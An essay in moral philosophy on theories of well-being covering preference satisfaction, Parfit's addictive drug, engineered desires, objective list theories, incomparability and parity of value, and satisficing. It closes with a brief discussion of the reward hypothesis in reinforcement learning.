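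The case for preference theory begins with respect for people's own judgement. People value friendship, truth, privacy and solitude as well as pleasure. If a woman's life is full of the things she wants, and she thinks it a good life, Heathwood finds it arrogant to tell her that she is wrong because it contains too little enjoyment. Parfit repeats a story that Sigmund Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. A preference theorist can say that this choice was good for Freud, whereas Bentham would have to say that Freud chose the worse state.

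The theory also gives a plausible account of pain. Parfit mentions that people who take certain drugs report that their sensations are unchanged but that they no longer dislike them. We would call such a drug an effective painkiller. This suggests that pain is bad because we dislike it, rather than the reverse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists turned to preferences because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas people's choices can reveal what they prefer. A ranking taken from choices supports only the representation claim, that numbers can stand for the order of someone's options. A theory on which well-being is a total of satisfied preference also requires a measure of how strong each preference is.

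### Which preferences count

Every version of the theory leaves some preferences out. Only intrinsic preferences count, meaning preferences for something for its own sake. Heathwood, for example, wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so turning it on does him no good if no music plays.

Remote preferences are harder to exclude. Shelly Kagan imagined a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. It would be absurd to say that he is better off if it is. Parfit's limit to preferences about one's own life excludes this one. But in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood objects that the limit also excludes a fan's wish for her team to win, which may matter to her as much as many of her wishes about herself.

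In his 2006 paper, Heathwood instead holds that well-being consists in wanting things and believing that one is getting them, whether or not the belief is true. He argues that pleasure is this combination too, and concludes that the best preference theory and the best hedonism are one theory. This version doesn't help anyone who adopted preference theory to avoid the experience machine objection, because the machine supplies all the beliefs. Heathwood accepts that result. He thinks a deceived life can be high in well-being, and that we judge it worse because it does badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement.

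It also matters when a person has a preference. Suppose you have always wanted rock and roll at your fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party your taste changes to easy listening. If past preferences count in full, decades of wanting rock outweigh one week, and your friends should play music you no longer want. Heathwood's solution is to count a preference only while the person has it. This differs from counting only what someone wants today. In the Stanford entry's example, an angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. A theory that adds up satisfaction over his whole life can explain why he should put the gun down.

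### Adding up preferences

Parfit calls a theory summative if it gives a positive number to each satisfied preference and a negative number to each frustrated one, with the size depending on the preference's strength. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, treats this proportionality as one of the two claims that define the whole family of theories. The other is that nothing except satisfied and frustrated preferences affects well-being in itself. The total is then

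W = (strengths of satisfied preferences) − (strengths of frustrated preferences).

Suppose a violinist wants to play in an orchestra (strength 8), to live near her sister (5) and to keep a garden (2). If she takes an orchestra job in a distant city and rents a flat there, her satisfied preferences minus her frustrated ones come to 8 − 5 − 2 = 1. If she stays at home, the total is 5 + 2 − 8 = −1, so the job is better for her.

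As Parfit says, the choice of unit makes no difference, because doubling every strength doesn't change the ranking. The zero is also less of a problem than it was for Bentham, since a preference of zero strength is just indifference. Strength is harder to measure. Mariqueo-Russell argues that people's desires do not always motivate them in proportion to their strength, so how far a preference moves someone to act may not be a reliable measure. Preferences are also difficult to count. If the violinist wants to play in an orchestra and also wants to play in this orchestra, someone has to decide whether her new job satisfies one preference or two.

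People may also want different things in the different lives open to them. Parfit can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he does, he will be glad he did it. If we used only the preferences he ends up with, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore scores each evening by the preferences he would have during it. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* (6) and only mildly glad to have gone to the party (2), reading gives him the better evening. This repair is sensible, but it means one life can score higher than another just because the person living it has come to want different things.

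### The addictive drug

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is in itself neither pleasant nor painful. It would become very painful if you did not satisfy it within an hour, but he will give you ample supplies, so this will never happen. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret it, but not strongly, since the main drawback is having to carry the drug around.

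Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10, the preference not to be an addict has a strength of 3, and the two lives are otherwise the same. If the summing theory counts both afresh each day, a day with the drug is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and a day without it is worth 3. Over 40 years, or 14,600 days, taking the drug yields 102,200 and refusing it yields 43,800. Taking the drug gives the higher total whenever the morning desire is more than twice as strong as the preference against addiction. Parfit finds it implausible that he would be doing you a favour by giving you the drug, and people who aren't hedonists can agree with him.

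A natural repair is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this fails for pain. Someone in great pain intensely wants not to be in that state, but she would prefer not to have this desire, because the state would not be painful if she did not dislike it. Ignoring her desire would therefore imply that her pain is not bad for her.

Parfit therefore proposes to count only global preferences, those about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You already considered the morning desires when you decided that you would rather not be an addict, so they do not count again. Becoming an addict now scores −3 and staying free scores 3. Counting only global preferences also lets him prefer fifty excellent years to an endless life barely worth living, a choice much like the one between Haydn and the oyster.

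Heathwood says the drug case does not persuade him to give up summing. He does not explain why in the 2006 paper, but his account of pleasure suggests a reason. If the addict wants the injection only to prevent the pain, her desire is not intrinsic and adds nothing to the total. If she wants it for its own sake and believes that she is getting it, then on his account she is enjoying it, and Parfit cannot stipulate that she gets no pleasure. This reply succeeds only if that account is right, and many people have got something they badly wanted and felt nothing. Heathwood would say that they stopped wanting it as soon as they had it.

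The whole-life theory has a weakness that does not depend on any account of pleasure, which is that a drug can change a global preference as easily as a craving. Parfit stipulates that the addict goes on regretting the drug. Suppose the drug also made people glad to be addicts, and this preference had a strength of 8. The person who refuses would score 3 by the preferences of her own life, and the addict would score 8 by the preferences of hers, so the theory would favour taking the drug.

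### Adaptive and engineered preferences

Preferences also change without drugs. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it because she could not get what she wanted before. A pianist who injures her hand may lose her wish to perform and come to love teaching. A girl whose family will not let her go to school may stop wanting an education. Most people would admire the pianist's adjustment and think the girl has suffered a second loss. On the summing theory, both have simply exchanged a frustrated preference for a satisfied one.

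Even before the exchange, the theory implies that a person should make it. Suppose a man can acquire either a preference for travelling to Mars, with a strength of 9 and a 1 per cent chance of being satisfied, or a preference for taking up woodworking, with a strength of 5 and a 90 per cent chance. The first preference has an expected score of 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 9 = −8.82, and the second has an expected score of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. He should therefore choose woodworking, which seems reasonable enough.

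The example of Mars and woodworking comes from Forrester (2024), *The desire machine*, where it leads to a more extreme case. If preferences that are easy to satisfy are better to have, the best are those that the world already satisfies. Forrester imagines a minor brain operation that makes people want everything that happens. Nothing ever frustrates them, but they lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy. Unlike the experience machine, which simulates a world to fit a person's desires, the desire machine changes her desires to fit the real world. Forrester argues that hedonists and preference theorists must both recommend it, because its users are pleased with everything and have all their preferences satisfied.

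Heathwood's guide to Parfit describes a less extreme case. Your present life is good, but some of your desires go unfulfilled. An eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, on condition that you never go back to your old life. A complacency pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop you missing what you left.

A preference is satisfied when the world matches what someone wants. A person can produce that match by changing the world or by changing her wants, which are brain states that surgery or a pill might alter directly. This brings preference theory closer than it seemed to the claim that value is the reading of a stored quantity. Nobody can write a novel by altering her own brain, but someone who wants to write one might be made to want something she already has.

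### Replies and what they cost

One reply is to judge a change by the preferences that the person has before it. You do not now want to be an addict or to abandon your friends, so the drug and the billionaire's offer are bad for you, however content you would be afterwards. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a view of this kind, on which a pill that replaced someone's loved ones and goals could be worse for her, even if it raised her lifetime satisfaction, when she would rather honour the attachments she has. (Some designs for reinforcement learning agents use a similar rule, and have the agent judge any change to its reward function by the current one.)

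But the rule counts against good changes of preference as well as bad ones. Someone who stops wanting a thing usually stops working for it, so by her present preferences almost any loss of a preference looks like a mistake. Forrester points out that on this view we should never have given up the desires we had as children. The birthday party at which nobody wants the music is also a problem for this rule. And the rule does not resolve the case of the girl who grew up without hope of school, if she never had an earlier preference to appeal to.

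A different reply is to count only informed preferences, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford entry gives a case where this helps. An orphan raised in a monastery can remain a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He chooses to remain because he has no idea what the other lives are like, and he might choose differently if he knew more. The girl might also choose differently if she knew what schooling offers.

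But information does not remove the engineered preferences. Parfit's addict already knows everything about the drug and still wants it each morning, and someone who has had Forrester's operation could study every fact about her situation and approve of all of them. Heathwood points out more generally that irrational desires can survive full information, and that a fully informed person can still change her mind about what she wants for its own sake. In John Rawls's example, a person who could do important mathematics prefers to count blades of grass. If she is fully informed and still prefers the grass, an informed-preference theorist has to say that counting is best for her. If he replies that anyone who grasped the facts about what is worth doing would choose the mathematics, he is relying on facts about value and has become an objective list theorist.

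Forrester considers whether a change in desires is acceptable only if the new desires develop coherently from the old ones. The operation would fail that test, but so would growing up, since few adults' desires developed coherently from the ones they had at five. The test also concerns only whether someone should have the operation. Once she has had it, more of her desires are satisfied, so the theory still implies that she is better off.

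The remaining reply changes the formula. Suppose frustration counts against a life but satisfaction adds nothing, so that

W = −(strengths of frustrated preferences).

On this view, creating a desire and satisfying it achieves nothing. The addict's injections add nothing to her score and her regret subtracts 3 a day, so she should refuse the drug. But the reply fails against Forrester's operation. Suppose a woman's satisfied preferences have a total strength of 60 and her frustrated ones a total of 40. After the operation, her desires have a total strength of 100, all satisfied. Judged by her old preferences, things have got worse. She no longer works for what she used to want, so 30 of the strength of those preferences is now satisfied and 70 is frustrated.

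| What counts | Drug, per day: take / refuse | Operation: have it / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences in the life in question | 7 / 3 | 100 / 20 |
| Only preferences held before the change | −3 / 3 | −40 / 20 |
| Only frustrations in the life in question | −3 / 0 | 0 / −40 |

If only frustrations count, the operation gives her the highest score a life can have. So would a pill that removed all her preferences without replacing them. A person who loves her work, her children and her garden but has one disappointment scores worse than someone who has never wanted anything. This problem seems to me more serious than those facing the other replies, because on this theory nothing can be good for anyone except as relief from frustration.

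Forrester's own solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, which depends on how desirable its object is. If the morning injection has a weight of 0.1, a desire for it of strength 10 adds only 1 to the total, which no longer makes up for the regret. Someone who has had the operation wants every injustice that occurs, but those desires would count for little or nothing. The weights can differ between individuals. For example, dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. But the weights cannot come from the desires themselves, so Forrester accepts that his theory is no longer purely subjective.

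Mariqueo-Russell's defence of preference theory supports a more modest version of this diagnosis. He considers four objections and thinks plausible claims about human psychology are enough to answer three of them. The fourth concerns preferences that change over time, and he says the theory itself has to become more complicated to deal with them.

### The experience machine again

*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, argues that if Nozick's experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for preference theories.

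One objection to preference theories closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism. In Bramble's version, some people seem to have no desire for real friends or real achievements, and would welcome the experience machine. If plugging in were bad only for those who have such desires, we should say that it would be best for these people. Bramble thinks we tend to feel instead that they are making a mistake, and not one about their own preferences.

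The article's other objection concerns whether someone who accepts preference theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose the woman with 60 units of satisfied preference and 40 of frustrated preference wants real achievements, so the machine would at present be bad for her. If she could first replace her preferences with an overriding desire for programmed experiences, the machine would satisfy that desire completely. If each life is scored by the preferences she has in it, she would do better to change her desires and then plug in.

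She can reply that she has no reason to want this, because she wants to write a novel, not to have a high total of satisfied preferences. A theory of well-being does not require anyone to care about well-being above everything else, so she may refuse. But the theory still implies that by refusing she gives up a better life, and most critics find that hard to believe.

Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that Nozick's thought experiment assumes preference theory, so it cannot count for or against that theory or any other. This is a fair objection to arguments that infer what is good for people from what they would choose. It has less force against Bramble's argument, which relies on a direct judgement that the enthusiast is missing something, even though she wants nothing that the machine lacks.

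A preference theorist can deny that judgement. She might say that people who already want contact with reality find it hard to imagine not wanting it, and so see a loss where there is none. This is reasonable, and the painkiller case gives it some support, since a sensation that nobody minds does seem harmless. But it is less convincing for achievement and friendship than for pain. The Stanford entry follows Aristotle in holding that we want such things because we think them good, rather than the other way round. A novelist who lost her ambition overnight, for example, would probably not conclude that her books had never been worth writing.

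## Objective lists and goods without a common scale

A novelist's books may have been worth writing even if she no longer cares about them. Objective list theorists add that the achievement is good for her whether or not she wants it. Their theory deals fairly easily with cases that are problems for rival theories. P, who really wrote her novel, is better off than Q, whose machine replayed the experience, because only P achieved anything. The girl who stops wanting an education still loses by not getting one. Someone who has had Forrester's operation gains nothing by wanting whatever happens, since her new desires bring her no friends or knowledge.

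Objective list theory also has its own difficulty, because goods such as friendship and achievement may have no common unit. Bentham, by contrast, could compare two evenings by the pleasure in each, and a preference theorist can compare two jobs by the strength of the preferences they satisfy.

### What is on the list, and why

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, lists six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples, and *The Elements of Well-Being* has almost the same five. The legal philosopher John Finnis had earlier listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion, but not pleasure.

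Fletcher distinguishes between listing goods and explaining why they are good. The Ten Commandments list wrong actions, whereas the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains their wrongness without listing them. Similarly, preference theory says that things are good for a person because she wants them, but we have to find out what she wants to know which things are good for her. Hedonism lists one good, pleasure, and a hedonist may hold that nothing further explains why it is good.

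Fletcher argues, against a common view, that hedonism respects a person's own attitudes no more than longer lists of goods do. His example is an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, hedonism implies that it is good for him, although he does not want it. Hedonism and objective list theory therefore differ mainly in how many goods they recognise. Monism is the view that there is only one basic kind of good, and pluralism is the view that there are several.

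### Arbitrary lists and unwanted goods

Since the lists differ, a critic may suspect that they are arbitrary. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) presents this as a dilemma for pluralists. If everything on the list shares a feature that makes it good, pluralists must explain why they need the list and not just the feature. If there is no shared feature, they must explain why these items are on the list and no others.

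Some pluralists answer that the goods on the list do share a feature. Perfectionists hold that knowledge and friendship are good for people because they develop human nature, much as certain things are good for a cactus because they help it flourish as a cactus. This unifies the list but makes it depend on a theory of human nature, and perfectionists must then explain why envy and cruelty, which are also common in humans, are not on the list.

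Rice's version of the theory identifies no underlying feature, and Fletcher argues that it doesn't need one, because all explanations stop somewhere. Hedonists soon run out of explanations for why pleasure is good for people, as do preference theorists for why getting what one wants is good. This is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but a hedonist can still say that her theory is simpler, because it leaves only one claim unexplained, while Fletcher's leaves six.

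Fletcher also describes testing a list by imagining two people who have exactly the same goods, then adding something new to one of the lives, such as knowledge of astronomy. If that person now seems better off, that is evidence that knowledge belongs on the list. If adding more of something already on the list seems to make no difference, that is evidence for removing it. The evidence is not conclusive, because we might be responding to the usefulness of knowledge or counting one good twice. Fletcher suggests that knowledge may not need its own place, since it seems to benefit people when they achieve an intellectual goal or exercise an intellectual virtue, and his list already includes achievement and virtue.

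The other common objection is that a list might count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any way. This is a fault of any theory on which people benefit from performing a certain social role however much they loathe it. Fletcher replies that every good on his list includes a favourable attitude as a part. Friendship requires affection, and achieving something requires having aimed at it.

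This answers Railton better for friendship than for achievement. Crisp's R writes a great novel but takes no pleasure in it. She aimed to write it, so on Fletcher's theory the novel is an achievement and makes her better off. But a person can aim at something out of duty, or because her parents expect it, and feel nothing when she succeeds. If Railton's condition requires more than having an aim, R does not meet it.

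On hybrid theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Parfit and Joseph Raz among others, a worthwhile thing benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. R gains nothing from her novel until she takes some pleasure in it. The strictest version holds that nothing else benefits anyone, so the man who delights in counting blades of grass gains nothing, because counting grass is not worthwhile. That version has trouble explaining the benefit of a hot bath on a cold day, which is surely good for the bather even if lying in warm water is no more worthwhile than counting grass. A hybrid theorist can accept simple pleasures as a separate good, but then the grass-counter's enjoyment also does him some good.

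Critics sometimes add that objective lists are élitist because they imply that something like opera may be good for people who neither like nor want it. According to the encyclopedia, a theory could be both élitist and true. Accepting a theory of well-being also doesn't justify forcing opera on others, and autonomy may itself be on the list.

### Can several goods make one total?

Suppose a woman can become a surgeon in a distant city or a teacher in her home town, and someone has scored both lives out of 10 for three goods. The simplest way to combine the scores is to give each good a weight and add up the weighted scores.

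| Good | Weight | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Friendship | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Pleasure | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **37** | **34** |

The surgeon's life has the higher total. If we swap the weights for achievement and friendship, the surgeon's total is 31 and the teacher's is 38. The weights set the exchange rates between goods. In the table, two points of achievement make up for three points of friendship. Fletcher's theory includes no such rates. He leaves open how important his six goods are relative to one another, and whether a life needs some of them to count as good at all.

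A pluralist who accepts a weighted sum can say how much better one life is than another and still reject the amount claim. A basket of bread and soap may be worth £30 without containing any money. In the same way, 37 is a score for the surgeon's life, not an amount of some further ingredient that achievement and friendship both contain.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that people weigh goods within their lives like this. According to the Stanford entry, he argued that a useful notion of well-being would mark out a sphere in which gains compensate for losses, and that no such sphere exists, because giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. The entry replies that donating blood feels like a sacrifice but visiting the dentist does not. A dental patient weighs present pain against future pain, and someone considering a well-paid job far from their friends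 similarly weighs money against friendship. These examples show that people make such trade-offs, but not that they use a fixed exchange rate.

There may be no fixed rate because goods can interact. On a strict hybrid theory, a life's value might be

W = achievement × enjoyment of it.

R scores zero however much she achieves, because her enjoyment is zero. An extra point of achievement adds 2 to the score of someone whose enjoyment is 2, and 9 to the score of someone whose enjoyment is 9. Fixed weights can't reproduce this, because the value of a point of achievement depends on the rest of the life. Interactions can also reverse a good's effect. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the example of a life that extra pleasure makes worse by unbalancing it. Interactions therefore rule out a weighted sum but not a single scale, because each life still gets a single score.

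One good might also have absolute priority. Suppose we compare lives by friendship first, and look at the other goods only to break ties. The teacher is then better off than the surgeon, and would be even if the surgeon had perfect scores for achievement and pleasure. With whole-number scores, a single formula can still produce this ranking. Achievement and pleasure together contribute at most 40 points in the table, so if we multiply friendship by 41, they can never make up for a one-point difference in friendship. The surgeon gets 41 × 3 + 31 = 154 and the teacher gets 41 × 8 + 18 = 346. If friendship and the other goods can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, no multiplier is large enough, and utility theorists exclude such rankings with an axiom of continuity.

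As with Mill's higher pleasures, the smallest gain in friendship then outweighs everything else. A milder rule gives priority to a good only up to a threshold. For example, one might think that nobody has a good life without friends, but that someone with eight close friends should not give up her career for a ninth.

### The small-improvement argument

Any of these rules ranks every pair of lives. If the small-improvement argument is right, some pairs can't be ranked. Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who presented it in 1974, and notes that Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used it later. In her example, you can become a corporate lawyer or a philosopher, and the details are chosen to make it as plausible as possible that neither career is better. Chang then compares the philosopher's career with the same legal career at a salary $1,000 higher.

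1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other. From 2 and 3, they are therefore not equally good.
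5. So the legal career is not better than the philosophical career, not worse, and not equally good.

Two options are incomparable, as the term is used here, when neither is better and they are not equally good. The options must be compared in the same respect throughout, in this case goodness as a career. Otherwise, the extra money might improve the job in a respect that was not being compared. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, gives a version about creative genius, in which Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, and a slightly improved Mozart is better than the real one but still no better than Michelangelo.

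If the premises are true, no assignment of numbers can represent the ranking of these careers. Suppose higher numbers stand for better careers. The two original careers must then get the same number, say 50, because neither is better. The improved legal career must get more than 50, which places it above the philosophical career, although by premise 3 it is not better. The argument therefore threatens even the modest representation claim, on which the numbers represent only order. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also concludes that such items lack even a purely ordinal measure.

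Chang also has a version that does not rely on a judgement about any particular pair. The legal career would be better than the philosophical one at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. Suppose a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, it must be neither better nor worse. If the careers were equally good at that salary, another 50 cents would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries differ by one dollar, which contradicts the supposition. So at that salary neither career is better and they are not equally good, which makes them incomparable.

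### Ignorance, incomparability, parity or vagueness

A defender of single scales can reply that premise 1 claims more than anyone knows. One career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, but the comparison is too complicated for us to tell. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of jasmine tea tastes better to you than the first, but no better than the coffee. You are the authority on which drink tastes better to you, so there seems to be nothing left for you to find out.

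Nobody has the same authority over careers. Here Chang imagines a hiring committee that has read everything two candidates have written, sought opinions from around the world and argued at length, and concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. The committee seems to have evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Chang asks why careful people would go wrong so systematically if one candidate were better. This makes the appeal to ignorance less attractive, but we would expect even careful people to miss small differences between very unlike things.

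Raz accepts the argument and concludes that such options cannot be compared, but he thinks that choosing between them can still be rational. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) reports his example of a pear and a banana, which may be incomparable as desserts even though your wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang objects that if your wanting the pear mattered to the comparison, Raz counts it twice, once in finding the fruits incomparable and again in choosing between them. If it did not matter to the comparison, he has replaced the original choice with another one, in which the pear is better.

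Chang thinks that the careers are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. (She uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options with no positive relation of value between them.) Her main argument compares Mozart's creativity with that of Michelangelo and of Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Improving Talentlessi slightly in one respect could hardly make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Repeating such improvements eventually leads to Michelangelo, so he and Mozart are comparable too. Yet by the small-improvement argument, neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

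A small change can sometimes determine whether two options are comparable. Suppose one society gives Ann 10 units of well-being and Ben 9, and another gives Ann 9 and Ben 10. On a rule that ranks one society above another only if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, neither ranks above the other. If Ann gets one more unit in the second society, it ranks above the first. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases where one consideration can be balanced against another, as salary can against pleasant working conditions.

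Chang explains parity by separating the size of a difference from its direction. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing and apple pie is sweet and comforting, so the difference in their tastiness is greater than zero, but it favours neither dessert. She says we find this puzzling because we expect values to behave like weights or lengths, where a difference that favours neither side must be zero. In another article, she calls part of this expectation "the standard view", on which differences in value always come in units and one of two things must be better unless they are equally good.

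The philosopher John Broome explains the same cases by vagueness. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe his example, a chain of churches running from a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey up to St Peter's in Rome. Stonehenge is more impressive than the chapel but less impressive than St Peter's. For some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not true, because it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the philosophical one, and another $1,000 is too little to settle the matter.

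Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose some churches in the middle of the chain were definitely neither more nor less impressive than Stonehenge. The ends of that stretch would presumably be vague. For a church just beyond the upper end, it would be false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is. Broome holds that when only one of two opposite comparisons is false, the other must be true, so the church would definitely be more impressive and the upper end would not be vague. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on this argument and describes a model that has room for both vagueness and incomparability. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without Broome's principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about hard choices.

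Chang replies that once someone has drawn a line in a borderline case, nothing is left to settle. Nobody wonders whether a barber made a mistake in counting a borderline man as bald, but a student who tosses a coin to decide whether to count law as the better career can still wonder whether it is. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness, so her case for parity depends on this contrast. The contrast is real, but borderline cases may differ from one another, and a student could keep worrying about one simply because so much depends on it.

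Other philosophers reject incomparability on logical and linguistic grounds. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue that the same principle holds for every comparative expression. Roughly, if "tall", "kind" or "good" applies at all to each of two things, at least one of them is at least as tall, kind or good as the other. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues conclude that all agents, including irrational ones, have complete preferences, and concede that such claims may seem absurd. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to arguments based on the principle that a good thing is always better than one that is not good. If that principle were true, two incomparable careers would have to be either both good or both not good.

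| Reading | The two careers | Can one scale represent them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, and nobody can tell which | Yes, though people cannot read it accurately |
| No comparison (Raz) | No relation of value holds between them | No; some options have no place relative to each other |
| Parity (Chang) | Comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No; of two numbers, one is always higher unless they are equal |
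| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | Several scales fit equally well, and none is uniquely correct |

On the vagueness view, if every weighting between the two weightings in the example is acceptable, the surgeon's life is better on some of them and the teacher's on others, but both lives are better than a lonely and idle one on all of them. The other readings allow clear comparisons too. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi. Chang points out that even if two goods have no common unit, a lifetime's achievement can plainly be better for someone than a slice of pie. Incomparability, if it exists, is a problem for choices between options of roughly similar merit. It rules out a single scale, but still allows most of the comparisons that people want to make.

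### What is valuable and how to respond to it

How good the options are is a separate question from what a person should do. A maximiser thinks she should choose the best option. If some options are incomparable, there may be no best one, but she can still choose an option that no other option beats.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon was mainly concerned with limits on people's time, information and ability to calculate. If another week of viewings would cost the seller £500 and raise the best offer by £300 on average, stopping now also maximises her expected proceeds. Satisficing in this form is often a sensible way to maximise when searching is expensive, or a substitute for maximising when nobody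 can work out which option is best.

Michael Slote, an American philosopher, defended a stronger version in the 1980s. He thought a person might reasonably turn down something better even when she knows about it and taking it has no drawback. For example, someone who has eaten a good lunch might decline a snack she would enjoy, just because she is content as she is. Critics ask what reason she has for declining. If the snack would spoil her dinner, or she admires moderation, declining may be the best option after all. If nothing counts against the snack, it is unclear why she should prefer less enjoyment to more. Slote answers that she needs no reason beyond already having enough. People who find contentment attractive in itself will accept this more easily.

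Satisficing is compatible with the amount claim, so an argument against always seeking more does not by itself rule out measuring value on one scale. A hedonist could hold that pleasure is the only good and that people may stop pursuing it once they have enough. "Good enough" is most precise when the threshold is marked on a scale. Similarly, a pluralist about value can be someone who maximises a weighted sum of different goods.

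Elizabeth Anderson and Scanlon object to maximising for another reason. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argued that people value things in different ways. We use tools, respect strangers, admire works of art and love our children, and loving a child is not a stronger form of the attitude we take to a useful tool. *Hard Choices* describes a related argument that some goods have no common unit. If one unit measured both children and beach holidays, losing a well-behaved daughter might be as bad as losing twenty holidays, and losing her troublesome brother only as bad as losing ten. A mother who thought of her children this way would misunderstand what it is to love them, even if she calculated correctly.

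Scanlon makes a similar point about friendship in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A person who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not show how much she valued friendship. Valuing friendship is largely being loyal to the friends one has, and wanting more friendship in the world is only a small part of it. Philosophers often call this the difference between honouring a value and promoting it. Someone who honours a value can still rank her options, as Chang notes, by how well each respects that value, whatever state of affairs results.

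The maximiser replies that loyalty can be counted among the outcomes. Suppose each friendship scores 10 and each betrayal −50. Betraying one friend to gain three others then scores 30 − 10 − 50 = −30, so she also refuses. She can say that Scanlon's example shows only that a good theory of value must count betrayals as well as friendships.

The reply is harder to defend when one betrayal would prevent others. Suppose a woman could stop five strangers from betraying their friends, but only by betraying her own friend. If only the betrayals count, betraying him scores −50 and refusing scores −250, so she ought to betray him. Someone who honours friendship in Scanlon's sense would refuse. The maximiser can accept the betrayal and say that loyalty is a good rule with rare exceptions, or change the scores so that an agent's own betrayals count ten times as much as other people's. The woman's betrayal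 then scores −500 on her own scale, against −250 for the strangers' betrayals, so she should refuse.

But on the scale of any one of the strangers, her refusal leads to a total of −700, with −500 for his own betrayal and −200 for the other four. If she goes ahead, her betrayal scores only −50. Her refusal leads to the better outcome on her scale and the worse one on his, so there is no longer a single amount of value for everyone to maximise. Further adjustments would be needed if she could betray one friend today to keep herself from betraying two next year, because on her own scale the one betrayal would score −500 and the two would score −1,000.

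With enough changes of this kind, a maximising theory can probably match almost any consistent set of judgements about what to do, but its numbers then no longer explain those judgements. The theorist gives betrayal a very low score because the woman ought to stay loyal, so the score cannot also be the reason she ought to.

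## When goals can be written as one number to maximise

A maximising theory can match only consistent judgements. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly what "consistent" must mean here by proving which preferences a number can represent. Their results also show which goals a designer can give to a reinforcement learning agent.

### The reward hypothesis

In his reward hypothesis of 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives.

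*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) gives examples of goals that one number can express. A program that plays the board game Go can receive 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A reward can also combine several objectives with weights, or trade a benefit now against one later. If a goal is too vague to define beyond "I'll know it when I see it", a person can watch the agent and supply the number.

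"Reward is enough" mainly argues that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, a thesis it distinguishes from Sutton's. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff its rivals. Researchers on Go once treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but the program AlphaZero learned to handle them all from the reward for winning. This shows that one number can be enough when the rules of a game already define success. It is weaker evidence about a goal such as bringing up a child well, because nobody has written a rule that defines success at it.

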